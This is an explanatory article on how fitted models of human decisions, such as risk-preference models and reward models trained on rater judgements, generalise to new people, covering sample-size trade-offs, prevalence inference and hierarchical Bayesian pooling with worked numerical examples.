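# Cross-Subject Generalisation of Fitted Models of Human Decisions

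## What a fitted decision model predicts

A decision model is a formula or program that gives the probability of each choice a person could make, given the options and a few numbers, called parameters, that describe the person. One parameter might represent how strongly someone avoids risk, and another how fast they learn from rewards. Researchers can't observe parameters directly, so they estimate them from recorded choices, often those of a few dozen volunteers. Economists fit such models to choices between lotteries, psychologists and neuroscientists fit them to choices in learning tasks, and AI developers fit similar models to people's judgements of chatbot answers.

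Researchers usually want to know about more people than the volunteers they studied. Cross-subject generalisation means predicting the choices of people whose data were not used to fit the model. A "subject" is a person whose choices, ratings or brain activity were recorded. Success depends on the model, on how much people differ, and on the kind of prediction, since a model can be good at one kind and useless at another.

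### A sure 40 or a chance of 100

Suppose a person can have 40 for certain, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 50 on average, yet many people prefer the 40. A common model of such choices gives an amount x the utility x^ρ, a number for how much the amount counts in the decision. If ρ is 1, utility is proportional to money and only the average payoff matters. If ρ is below 1, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, which makes the gamble less attractive. A lower ρ therefore describes a more risk-averse person.

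The gamble's utility is the chance of winning times the utility of the prize, 0.5 × 100^ρ, and the utility of the sure amount is 40^ρ. With ρ = 0.8 these are about 19.9 and 19.1, so the gamble is slightly better. With ρ = 0.5 they are 5 and about 6.3, so the sure amount is better. The two utilities are equal when ρ is about 0.76.

Real people waver, and may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A choice rule therefore turns the difference in utility into a probability. The logistic rule is a standard one:

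P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D)), where D = 0.5 × 100^ρ − 40^ρ

Here β (beta) is the person's sensitivity to the difference. At β = 0 they choose each option with probability 0.5, and when β is large they pick the option with the higher utility almost every time. With β = 0.5, the probability of taking the gamble is about 0.60 for a person whose ρ is 0.8 and about 0.34 for a person whose ρ is 0.5.

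Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) fitted this model separately to each of 40 people in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives* applies it to 20 people who chose between sure amounts and 50% gambles. Their median exponent was 0.83, and the middle half of the exponents spanned 0.20. A difference of that size has a large effect on choices in the running example. At β = 0.5, someone with ρ = 0.73 takes the gamble 46% of the time, and someone with ρ = 0.93 takes it 93% of the time.

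### Estimating ρ and β

The usual method, maximum likelihood, is to choose the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. For each choice, the model gives a probability q of gambling. The choice contributes log q if the person gambled and log(1 − q) if they didn't, and the sum over all choices is the log-likelihood. Suppose someone faces the question above ten times and gambles six times. With β at 0.5, a ρ of 0.8 gives a log-likelihood of 6 log 0.60 + 4 log 0.40, or about −6.7. A ρ of 0.5 gives about −8.1, which is lower, so 0.8 is the better estimate.

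In practice, a computer searches for the best values. The search can get stuck on a local peak, a set of values better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the standard advice to restart the search from many points. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 random starts for each estimate.

Different combinations of parameter values can also predict similar choices. A person with ρ = 1 and a β of only 0.04 would take the gamble about 60% of the time too, so ten answers to one question cannot distinguish someone who is mildly risk-averse and fairly consistent from someone who is indifferent to risk and erratic. Changing the sure amount to 50 helps distinguish them, because the mildly risk-averse person then gambles 19% of the time and the erratic one 50%. Experiments therefore vary the options.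 Pan and colleagues used 28 pairs, with gambles on both sides of the point where a risk-neutral person would be indifferent.

A model can have a high log-likelihood on the data it was fitted to and still predict new choices poorly. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person did. It fits perfectly but can't predict the next choice. More commonly, a model overfits when its parameters capture accidents of the particular data along with the pattern, so it performs better on those data than it will on any others. Researchers therefore test predictions on held-out data, which they exclude from fitting. Pan and colleagues report that their model predicted 84.95% of choices, compared with 50% by chance. But they estimated each person's parameters from those same sessions, so this figure measures fit and is weaker evidence of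 how well the model would predict new choices.

### Variation within and between people

Within-person variance is how much one person's behaviour varies around their own average. Between-person variance is how much a parameter, a model's error, or the rate of gambling differs from one person to another. If a gamble is scored as 1 and a sure choice as 0, a single choice by one of the two people with ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, picked at random, has a variance of about 0.249. Within-person variance accounts for 0.233 of that and between-person variance for only 0.016, so an observer can infer almost nothing from one choice about who made it. Averaging 100 choices from each person reduces the within-person part to about 0.002 but leaves the between-person part at 0.016, because more data from the same two people does not make them more alike.

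Human behaviour is less regular than a fitted model predicts, partly because people's parameters seem to change. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled repeated measurements of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. It estimated the reliability of those measurements, which is roughly the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choices between gambles. A pattern across people may not hold within each person either. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes data in which people who felt more fear also avoided more, but a few individuals, tracked over time, seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

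Researchers can fit a model to a group in three ways. Complete pooling estimates one parameter set for everyone. For the two people above, it gives a ρ near 0.74 and a predicted gambling rate of 0.47, which are wrong for both. No pooling estimates a separate set for each person, as *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) does with power utility and a logistic rule, but the estimates are imprecise for people who made few choices. Partial pooling, or hierarchical modelling, estimates the individual and group parameters together. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that each person's estimate then falls between the one their own data would give and the group's, closer to whichever is more precise.

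Complete pooling limits how accurately a model can predict people's decisions, whatever its formula. People value the same lottery differently, and *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that a model with one prediction per lottery cannot match all of their valuations.

### Four uses of a fitted model

A researcher might want a fitted model to predict more choices by the same people, choices by new people, or choices in new tasks. Or they might want it to reveal what people value. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence that the model will succeed at the next.

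Within-person generalisation, which means predicting more choices by the same people, is the least demanding kind. A model with ρ estimated from half of someone's choices should predict the other half well, as long as the person doesn't change. But people can change after seeing how others choose. In a study by Pan and colleagues, participants made choices, watched those of a cautious or an adventurous stranger, and then chose again for themselves. Their risk parameters shifted towards the stranger's, relatively more towards the cautious one, and the result replicated with 61 new people. A ρ estimated before participants watched the stranger would therefore have been slightly wrong afterwards.

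Suppose a model fits someone with ρ = 0.8 perfectly and is then applied to a new person with ρ = 0.5. The model predicts a gambling rate of 0.60, but the new person's rate is 0.34. Another thousand choices from the original person would not correct this error. To detect it, researchers have to hold out whole people, for instance by leaving out one subject at a time. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) reports separate tests for new people and future choices. In the first, the model is fitted to all participants but one and scored on the remaining participant's entire sequence of choices. In the second, it is scored on choices on future routes.

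A model can keep most of its predictive success without being fitted to data from the people it predicts. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) drew the parameters of theories of risky choice from ranges based on earlier research instead of fitting them to a sample, then used the theories to predict the sure amount that people considered as good as a lottery. Expected utility, the family to which the running example belongs, kept 85% of the predictive success it had after fitting. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities, kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Yet when Einsiedler used the same parameter ranges to describe a population of differing people, expected utility could not produce as much spread as the subjects showed, so a model that predicts decently on average can still describe the differences between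 people poorly.

New tasks cause a different problem. Suppose the sure amount in the example rises from 40 to 50 and the gamble stays the same. Both people should now lean towards the sure amount, the more risk-averse one more strongly. But the model predicts that the more risk-averse person (ρ = 0.5) gambles with probability 0.26, and the other (ρ = 0.8) with probability only 0.19. This happens because a higher ρ produces larger utilities (100^0.8 is about 40, while 100^0.5 is 10), so the same β acts on larger differences and makes that person's predicted choices more decisive.

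Giving each person their own β doesn't fix this for power utility. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) proves that whatever noise curve each person has, some pair of options will produce a reversal. In the paper's example, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and less noisy. Between a sure 8 and an even chance of 4 or 12, Anne picks the sure amount with probability 0.60 and Bob with 0.57. When all the amounts are tripled, the same parameters give 0.62 for Anne and 0.65 for Bob. A model could therefore describe both people well at small stakes and still rank them wrongly at larger ones. Some other utility functions avoid the problem.

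There is evidence that changing the task can worsen a fitted model's predictions more than changing the people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted two economic models and two flexible machine-learning methods to some groups of subjects and tested them on others. They divided each prediction error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, one of the flexible methods. When they kept only the groups that had faced the same lotteries, the methods did about equally well, so the flexible methods' larger errors came mainly from the new lotteries.

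Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, found something similar with a language model that they trained on the decisions of about 600 people in twelve tasks. The model beat Centaur, an earlier model of the same kind, on held-out participants, but its gains shrank on tasks left out of training. On the task most like the running example, a one-shot choice between a safe and a risky option, it tied with Centaur for new participants and did slightly worse when the task itself was new. Part of the difficulty may lie in people rather than in the models, since a ρ fitted to one task may not be right for another. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average correlation between different measures of risk preference at only 0.17. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six tests of risk preference and found that a person's results did not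 agree across tests.

Even a model that predicted every choice in every task would not show what people value without assumptions beyond the choices themselves. If we change the example person's utility to −x^ρ, they prefer less money. If we also change their β to −0.5, they tend to choose the option they like less. The two minus signs cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same and no further choices could distinguish the two descriptions. This problem also occurs in real data. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) mentions three participants who always took the less risky lottery and, where both options were certain, the smaller sum. The models could fit their choices perfectly by treating them as people who love risk, like money, and always choose the opposite of what they prefer.

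### Why AI alignment is concerned

The same problems arise in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because developers train systems for people in general on data from particular people, such as the roughly 40 labellers who supplied data for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their counterpart to the decision model is a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of AI outputs to score new outputs. It typically uses the same logistic rule, with a learned score in place of x^ρ. According to Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, it also usually treats all raters as one person, which is complete pooling. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% another, a system that always gives the more popular answer leaves the 49% unhappy every time. Barreto and colleagues distinguish predicting new judgements by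 the same raters from predicting the judgements of any user, and they argue that a model that does not account for who is judging achieves neither.

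## What a few people can show about a population

Forty labellers can produce a very large dataset if each of them judges thousands of chatbot answers, but the number of labellers still limits what a developer can conclude about everyone else. A short calculation shows how much it limits those conclusions, and the same calculation applies to laboratory studies of choice.

### More choices or more people

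Suppose researchers want to know the average sure amount that people would accept in place of a certain gamble, and each choice gives a noisy reading of one person's amount. If μ is the population average, reading j from person i is

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here a_i is the difference between person i's own average and μ, and e_ij is the random error in that reading. The a_i have variance τ² (the between-person variance) and the errors have variance σ² (the within-person variance). According to Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, almost every test in psychology and brain imaging that generalises an average effect to a population implicitly uses this model.

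Averaging n readings from one person reduces the error variance to σ²/n but leaves a_i as it was, so one person's average varies around μ with variance τ² + σ²/n. Averaging over m independently chosen people divides that by m:

variance of the estimated population mean = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

Suppose a study can collect 5,000 choices, with τ = 1 and σ = 2. Five people making 1,000 choices each give a variance of 1/5 + 4/5,000 = 0.2008, while a thousand people making 5 choices each give 1/1,000 + 4/5,000 = 0.0018. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the error, is about 0.45 for the five people and 0.04 for the thousand. Unlimited further choices from the same five people would only reduce the variance to 0.2, the same as 25 people making one choice each.

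An analyst who treats the 5,000 choices as independent, though they came from five people, will calculate a standard error of about 0.03, which is roughly fourteen times too small.

Recruiting people costs money, so one choice per person is rarely the best use of a budget. If recruiting someone costs as much as r choices, the variance given by the formula is lowest for a given budget when each person makes (σ/τ) × √r choices. With the values above and r = 25, that is 10 choices each.

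### A bound for reward models

Barreto and colleagues prove a related result for reward models. In their set-up, developers draw m raters at random from the population and show each of them n pairs of answers. A model c predicts which answer each rater prefers in each pair. Its loss on a pair, which measures how badly it did, is the negative log-likelihood, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. L_S(c) is the average loss over the mn recorded judgements, and L_D(c) is the average loss over the whole population, which the developers want to know.

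Their Proposition 1 holds for any model c, any positive m and n, and any δ greater than 0 and no greater than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D(c) − L_S(c)| ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the within-person variance, which the paper writes as E[V(ℓ_c | H)], where ℓ_c is the loss of model c and H is a randomly drawn person. It measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same person, averaged over people. B is the between-person variance, written V(E[ℓ_c | H]), and measures how much people's average losses differ. δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A smaller δ makes g larger and the bound looser.

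W/n + B is the variance of one rater's average loss, just as σ²/n + τ² was the variance of one person's average reading. The bound comes from applying Bernstein's inequality to the m raters' averages. This inequality is a standard limit on how much the mean of independent, bounded quantities can differ from its expected value.

More examples per rater shrink W/n but don't change B, so the bound approaches a constant as n grows. It goes to zero only as m grows, at a rate of 1/√m, so halving a small error takes about four times as many raters. The table compares the bound with the earlier variance formula for different splits of 5,000 examples, using δ = 0.05, W = 0.1 and B = 0.02 for the bound.

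| People | Examples each | Variance of the mean (τ = 1, σ = 2) | Bound on the error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.2008 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0208 | 0.085 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.0028 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |

The 0.55 for five raters is a very loose guarantee. The typical gap between the two losses, √((W/n + B)/m), would be only about 0.06. If both variances were zero, there would be no gap, but the formula for the guarantee would still give 0.49. For 500 raters the typical gap is about 0.008, so the larger group is much better, but by a factor of about eight rather than the factor of 23 between the guarantees.

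Proposition 1 also covers only a model fixed before seeing the data. Developers usually pick whichever model does best on the data, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance patterns in the sample. A second proposition allows for this by replacing g with ln(2K/δ), where K measures how many meaningfully different models were considered, and by doubling the result. With 1,000 candidates, the same variances, and 500 raters giving 10 examples each, it guarantees that the chosen model's loss is within about 0.09 of the best candidate's. With five raters, the figure exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so there is no guarantee.

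For a fixed total of mn examples, spreading them over more raters reduces the effect of B and does not increase the effect of W, so the bound is lowest with one example per rater. But a model that has to adapt to individuals can't learn to do so from one example per rater. For example, everyone in one population might take a gamble half the time, while in another population half the people always take it and the rest never do. With one choice per person, about 50% of the choices are gambles in both populations. A second choice from each person distinguishes the populations, because a person's two choices agree half the time in the first and always in the second.

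An adaptive reward model also needs repeated judgements to identify which differences between raters are stable. It needs some judgements from each new user too, and Barreto and colleagues used 10 to 30 in most of their tests. Adapting can reduce B where people disagree, since a model that predicts everyone about equally well has similar average losses across people, but where people agree it only adds parameters to estimate.

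### Whom the sample represents

Both formulas assume that the people recorded are a random draw from the population of interest. The condition that matters is exchangeability, which means that before seeing any data, researchers would expect the same results if they swapped a recorded person for an unrecorded one.

Volunteers break this condition when what led them to take part is related to how they choose. For example, people who dislike risk might avoid an experiment that pays by lottery. If the volunteers' average differs from the population's by b, the expected squared error of the estimate is b² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn), and collecting more data from volunteers does not reduce b². If b is 0.5, half the spread between people in the example above, the expected squared error is 0.2518 for a thousand volunteers making 5 choices each, compared with 0.2008 for five people drawn at random making 1,000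 choices each.

Psychologists mostly study convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to reach, often undergraduates and often Western. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* cites an argument by Hanin that arbitrarily small deviations from random sampling can have arbitrarily large effects on a statistical analysis. This is a worst case, and a small sampling bias does little harm to an estimated mean, but the sample alone cannot show how large the bias is.

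Researchers continue to select participants after recruitment when they decide whose data to exclude. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* warns that exclusion rules and design choices meant to improve experimental control can make results less general. For instance, dropping erratic responders from a study of gambles would raise the average β. Reward models have the same weakness. Barreto and colleagues point out that averaging over raters makes sense only if the raters represent the target users.

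Some statisticians ask for less than random sampling. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers may treat the items in an experiment as a sample even if they did not pick them fully at random, as long as they could have picked others, and it draws a parallel with participants. This seems right, but it supports conclusions only about people who could have been picked. For a study advertised on a campus, those are the students who might have answered the advertisement. Extending the result to adults in general requires a separate argument that b is small.

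### The dispute over small samples

The questions in an experiment are a sample too, and often a small one. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about words in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). An analyst treats a fixed effect as constant across the population and a random effect as varying. Clark objected that psychologists treated the words they happened to use as fixed and then drew conclusions about language in general.

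*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests participants, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results could hold up with new participants if the words stayed the same, but both conclusions about nouns and verbs in general would be wrong.

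Using only a few lotteries can mislead in the same way. If questions differ from one another with variance ω², and everyone answers the same k questions, the variance of the estimated mean gains a third term, ω²/k. Let ω be 1, like τ. A thousand people answering the same 5 questions then give a variance of 0.2018, the same as 5 people answering the same 1,000 questions. If each of the thousand people answers a different 5 questions, the variance falls to 0.0020. In *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) similarly split the variance in brain recordings into parts due to subjects, experimental conditions (such as the images shown) and noise. They warn that a test which allows only for differences between subjects does not justify conclusions about new conditions.

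The resulting errors can be large. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, with 500 trials for each version of the question. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording and 76.2% with another that meant the same. The usual margin of error for the first figure is only about 4 percentage points, because it accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would question a brain-imaging study that compared 5 highly variable subjects with 5 others, yet many make much the same comparison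 with stimuli.

Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, dispute that comparison's assumption that five subjects are too few. They defend designs that collect many observations from each of a few people, and they treat each person as a separate replication of the experiment. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, and it has held up since. Studies of vision often report two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign there of the replication failures that have troubled social psychology. They attribute this to precise measurement, quantitative theories and practised observers, none of which a larger sample supplies.

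They also argue that averages can hide what individuals do. If each person learns a task in one sudden jump, but at different times, the group's average rises smoothly, as if people had learned gradually. To show the effect on statistical tests, they simulated four people with 400 response times in each of four conditions. Some of the simulated people had an interaction, meaning that the effect of one experimental factor depended on another, and some had none. Tests on individuals detected the interaction more than 90% of the time where it existed. A test on the group average detected it nearly always when all four people had it, but about 30% of the time when any of them did not.

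The opposing case is that small studies are unreliable at the population level. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that studies with too little data to detect an effect reliably will usually miss it, and will overestimate its size when they do find it. Smith and Little reply that their designs collect plenty of data on each person, which is the level at which the theory applies. They concede that more participants are needed when the goal is to estimate population parameters, when observing people changes their behaviour, or when each person can supply only a little data.

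Whether five people are enough depends on τ. If τ is 0.1 among practised observers, five of them making 1,000 choices each give an estimated mean with a variance of 0.0028, the same as 500 people making 10 choices each when τ is 1. People may often differ this little in vision, but not in risk preference, at least judging by how widely the fitted exponents varied among the 20 people in the gambling study described earlier. A few subjects can show that a utility curve describes how each of them chooses, but their average ρ is a poor estimate of anyone else's. They also can't give a reliable estimate of τ, so a small study is weak evidence that its own sample was large enough.

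### Counting people instead of averaging them

Ince and colleagues offer a way to generalise from a few thoroughly tested people without estimating an average. They test for an effect separately in each person, count how many show it, and infer its prevalence, the proportion of the population that would show it in the same test. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* explains that the inference is necessary because the proportion in the sample does not by itself generalise to the population.

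If an effect has prevalence γ in a population, the chance that all 5 people in a study show it is γ⁵, ignoring false positives. That chance is 5% when γ is 0.55 and smaller when γ is lower, so a result of 5 out of 5 gives a 95% lower bound of 0.55 on the prevalence. For 20 out of 20, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86. To support a claim that at least 95% of people would show the effect, a study would need 59 people, all of whom showed it.

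Tests produce false positives. If each has a false-positive rate α, a randomly chosen person tests positive with probability (1 − γ)α + γ. With α at 5%, the lower bounds fall slightly, to 0.53 and 0.85. Ince and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version, which starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely and then updates on the number of positive tests. If false positives are ignored, this gives lower bounds of 0.61 and 0.87. The Bayesian version can also be used when only some people test positive. If 24 of 30 do, the best estimate is 0.79, with a 96% interval from 0.61 to 0.91.

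An effect can be common in a population even when its average is zero. Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people, with 500 trials each, whose individual effects varied around a population average of zero. The usual test correctly showed no average effect. Yet 32 people had a significant effect of their own, some positive and some negative, and the estimated prevalence was 0.62. A researcher who cares about direction has to count positive and negative effects separately.

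Estimating prevalence also changes the trade-off between testing more people and running more trials per person. Prevalence here means the share of the population with an effect that the test can detect, so more trials per person raise it by exposing weaker effects. Ince and colleagues find that the estimate depends mostly on the number of trials each person completes, while adding people mainly makes it less variable.

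For a decision model, the "effect" could be that the model describes a person's choices better than a rival model does. If it did so for all five people tested, that would support the claim that it does so for more than half of the population. It would not show how ρ is distributed in that population. If the five were volunteers, the claim would apply only to people who volunteer.

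## How hierarchical models pool people

Predicting a new person's choices requires some estimate of how ρ varies among people, which a count of the people a model describes does not provide. A hierarchical model estimates this variation by fitting each person's parameters and the population distribution together.

### Two levels

The lower level is the choice model from the running example, with separate parameters for each person. If person i can have an amount S for certain or a 50% chance of an amount G, then

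P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_i × D)), where D = 0.5 × G^ρ_i − S^ρ_i

The upper level describes how the parameters vary across people:

ρ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

log β_i ~ Normal(m, v²)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". μ is the population's average ρ, and τ is the standard deviation of ρ across people. Likewise, m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of β, which analysts use because it keeps β positive. The bell shape of both distributions is an assumption.

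*Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (Ahn, Haines and Zhang, 2017) describes free software that fits models of this kind. For gambles without losses, it offers the same two parameters as the running example and keeps ρ between 0 and 2.

Most analysts estimate the model by Bayesian methods. They start with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they assume about μ, τ, m and v before seeing the data. The choices then turn it into a posterior, which gives the probability of every combination of values after seeing the data:

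posterior ∝ P(choices | everyone's ρ and β) × P(everyone's ρ and β | μ, τ, m, v) × prior

A hierarchical model multiplies two factors for each person. The first is high when the person's parameters fit their choices, and the second is low when those parameters would be unusual in the population. An unusual estimate therefore needs strong evidence from the person's own choices.

### Shrinkage

Suppose someone's own choices, analysed alone, give an estimate r of their ρ with standard error s. If β, μ and τ are known and the errors are bell-shaped, the logarithm of the posterior for that person's ρ is, up to a constant,

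−(r − ρ)² / (2s²) − (ρ − μ)² / (2τ²)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when (r − ρ)/s² = (ρ − μ)/τ². Solving for ρ gives

estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Shrinkage is the pull of a person's estimate from r, the value fitted to their choices alone, towards the group mean μ. Suppose μ is 0.8, the standard deviation between people, τ, is 0.2, and r is 0.4. If the standard error of r, s, is 0.2, then the weight on r, w, is 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.60. If s is 0.05, w is 0.94 and the estimate is about 0.42. Standard errors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so the second case needs about sixteen times as many choices as the first.

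Setting τ to zero produces complete pooling, and letting it grow without limit produces no pooling, as the online textbook chapter *Individual Differences in Cognitive Strategies* points out. Everyone's data together determine where the model falls between these extremes.

Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it can increase error for unusual people. With τ and s both 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.04 using each person's own estimate, 0.04 using the group mean for everyone, and 0.02 using the shrunken estimate. But for someone whose true ρ is 0.4, the expected squared error is 0.05 with shrinkage and 0.04 without. In this example, about one person in twelve is far enough from the mean for shrinkage to increase their expected error.

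Ahn and colleagues illustrate the average gain with an earlier simulation in which 30 simulated people chose among four decks of cards. The hierarchical method recovered these people's true parameters better than separate maximum-likelihood fits did.

### Estimating both levels

The shrinkage formula depends on μ and τ, which researchers must estimate from the same people's data. Expectation-maximisation does this by alternating between two steps. The expectation step estimates each person's parameters given the current guess at the population distribution. The maximisation step then updates the population distribution given those estimates.

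For example, suppose three people, fitted separately, have ρ estimates of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, each with a standard error of 0.2, and the starting guess is μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

- In the first expectation step, w is 0.5, so the estimates become 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. Each has a remaining variance of w × s², or 0.02.
- In the first maximisation step, μ becomes the average of the three, 0.65. The new τ² is their average squared distance from 0.65, about 0.027, plus the remaining variance of 0.02. That makes τ about 0.22.
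- The second round moves μ to 0.73 and τ to 0.23. After many rounds they settle at 0.80 and 0.26, and the three people's estimates at 0.55, 0.80 and 1.05.

The remaining variance matters because shrunken estimates are closer together than people's true values. Leaving it out of this example would make τ smaller in every later round until it reached zero and the model treated all three people as identical.

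Real choices are yes-or-no answers, so the expectation step has no exact formula. In *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019) use a common shortcut called the Laplace approximation. It finds each person's most probable parameters and fits a bell curve to the probability peak there, with a sharper peak meaning less uncertainty. The researchers also warn against running an ordinary t-test on the shrunken estimates. The test assumes that each person's estimate is independent, but shrinkage uses everyone's data to produce each estimate, so the test finds too many effects that aren't there.

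Expectation-maximisation in this form returns one best value each for μ and τ. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead produces thousands of plausible combinations of all the unknowns, including everyone's ρ and β. In its simplest version, the computer starts from some combination and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new combination has a higher posterior probability. If the new combination is only half as probable as the old one, the computer accepts it half the time and otherwise keeps the old one. Over a long run, the chain of combinations spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. To get a 95% interval for τ, an analyst drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the τ values in the chain.

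Chains can get stuck, particularly when τ is small, because every ρ_i must then stay close to μ and the values can only move together. A standard remedy is to write ρ_i as μ + τ × z_i and sample z_i, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whatever τ is. Ahn and colleagues do this, with a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to propose changes.

Analysts run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the chains agree. Ahn and colleagues treat values above 1.1 as a failure. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, a 2026 study that uses their software, sets a stricter limit of 1.05. It ran four chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

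A researcher could also take μ and τ from an earlier study and use them as a fixed prior for new participants. In models of how people learn from rewards, a prior helps by ruling out implausible combinations of parameters that would fit the choices about equally well. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Reinforcement Learning* (van Geen and Gerraty, 2020) compared such a fixed prior with hierarchical modelling and found that the hierarchical model predicted held-out data better and needed less data, since it estimates the prior from the same people it is fitted to. The hierarchical model also does not assume that the earlier study's participants resemble the new ones.

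### Predicting a stranger

For a person with no recorded choices, the model averages its prediction over the population distribution:

P(gamble) = ∫ P(gamble | ρ) × Normal(ρ; μ, τ²) dρ

In the original question, a choice between 40 for certain and a 50% chance of 100, the average probability of gambling across people is 0.65 when μ = 0.8, τ = 0.2 and β is fixed at 0.5 for everyone. Using the average ρ alone would give 0.60, which is too low. People with a ρ of 1.0 gamble 99% of the time, while people with a ρ of 0.6 still gamble 35% of the time, so those above the mean raise the average more than those below it reduce it.

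The newcomer's first choice then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each ρ by the probability that someone with that ρ would have made that choice. If the newcomer gambles, their expected ρ rises from 0.80 to 0.87, and the predicted probability that they would gamble on the same question again rises to 0.75. If they take the sure amount, their expected ρ falls to 0.67 and the predicted probability of gambling falls to 0.46. After five sure choices in a row, that probability is 0.38.

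A completely pooled model could match the first prediction with a single ρ that yields 0.65, but it would keep predicting 0.65 whatever the newcomer did. The hierarchical model therefore offers more when some of the newcomer's choices are available, and its advantage depends on having τ right. If τ is too small, its predictions adjust too slowly to those choices, and if τ is too large, they adjust too much.

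The calculation also treats μ and τ as known. To allow for uncertainty about them, an analyst can draw μ and τ from the Markov chain, draw a new person's ρ from the resulting distribution, calculate the prediction, and average over many repetitions. Piray and colleagues derive an approximate formula for their own method, in which a new person's parameter follows a Student's t-distribution. This has heavier tails than a bell curve, and its degrees of freedom are one more than the number of people the model describes. The middle 95% extends 2.45 scale units either side of the mean with five people and 1.98 with 100, which is close to the bell curve's 1.96.

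### What five people reveal about the spread

A study with few people can't estimate τ precisely, even if it measures each of them perfectly. Suppose five people's values of ρ have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the population is bell-shaped, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.12 to 0.57. With 100 people and the same standard deviation, it runs from 0.18 to 0.23. Errors in the individual estimates would widen both intervals.

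The ends of the wider interval correspond to very different populations. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 0.12, about 5% of people have a ρ above 1, which means they prefer a gamble to its average payoff. If τ is 0.57, about 36% do. A larger τ also means less shrinkage, so the person whose own estimate was 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2, gets a final estimate of 0.69 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

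When the data contain so little information, the prior on τ has a large influence. The table compares two priors, again assuming the study measures everyone's ρ exactly and finds a standard deviation of 0.2. The flat prior treats all positive values of τ as equally likely. The half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, has a scale of 0.1 and so favours small values.

| People | Prior on τ | Median estimate of τ | 95% interval |
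|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flat | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| 5 | Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| 100 | Flat | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| 100 | Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

With five people, the upper limit under one prior is more than three times the limit under the other, but with 100 people the choice of prior makes little difference.

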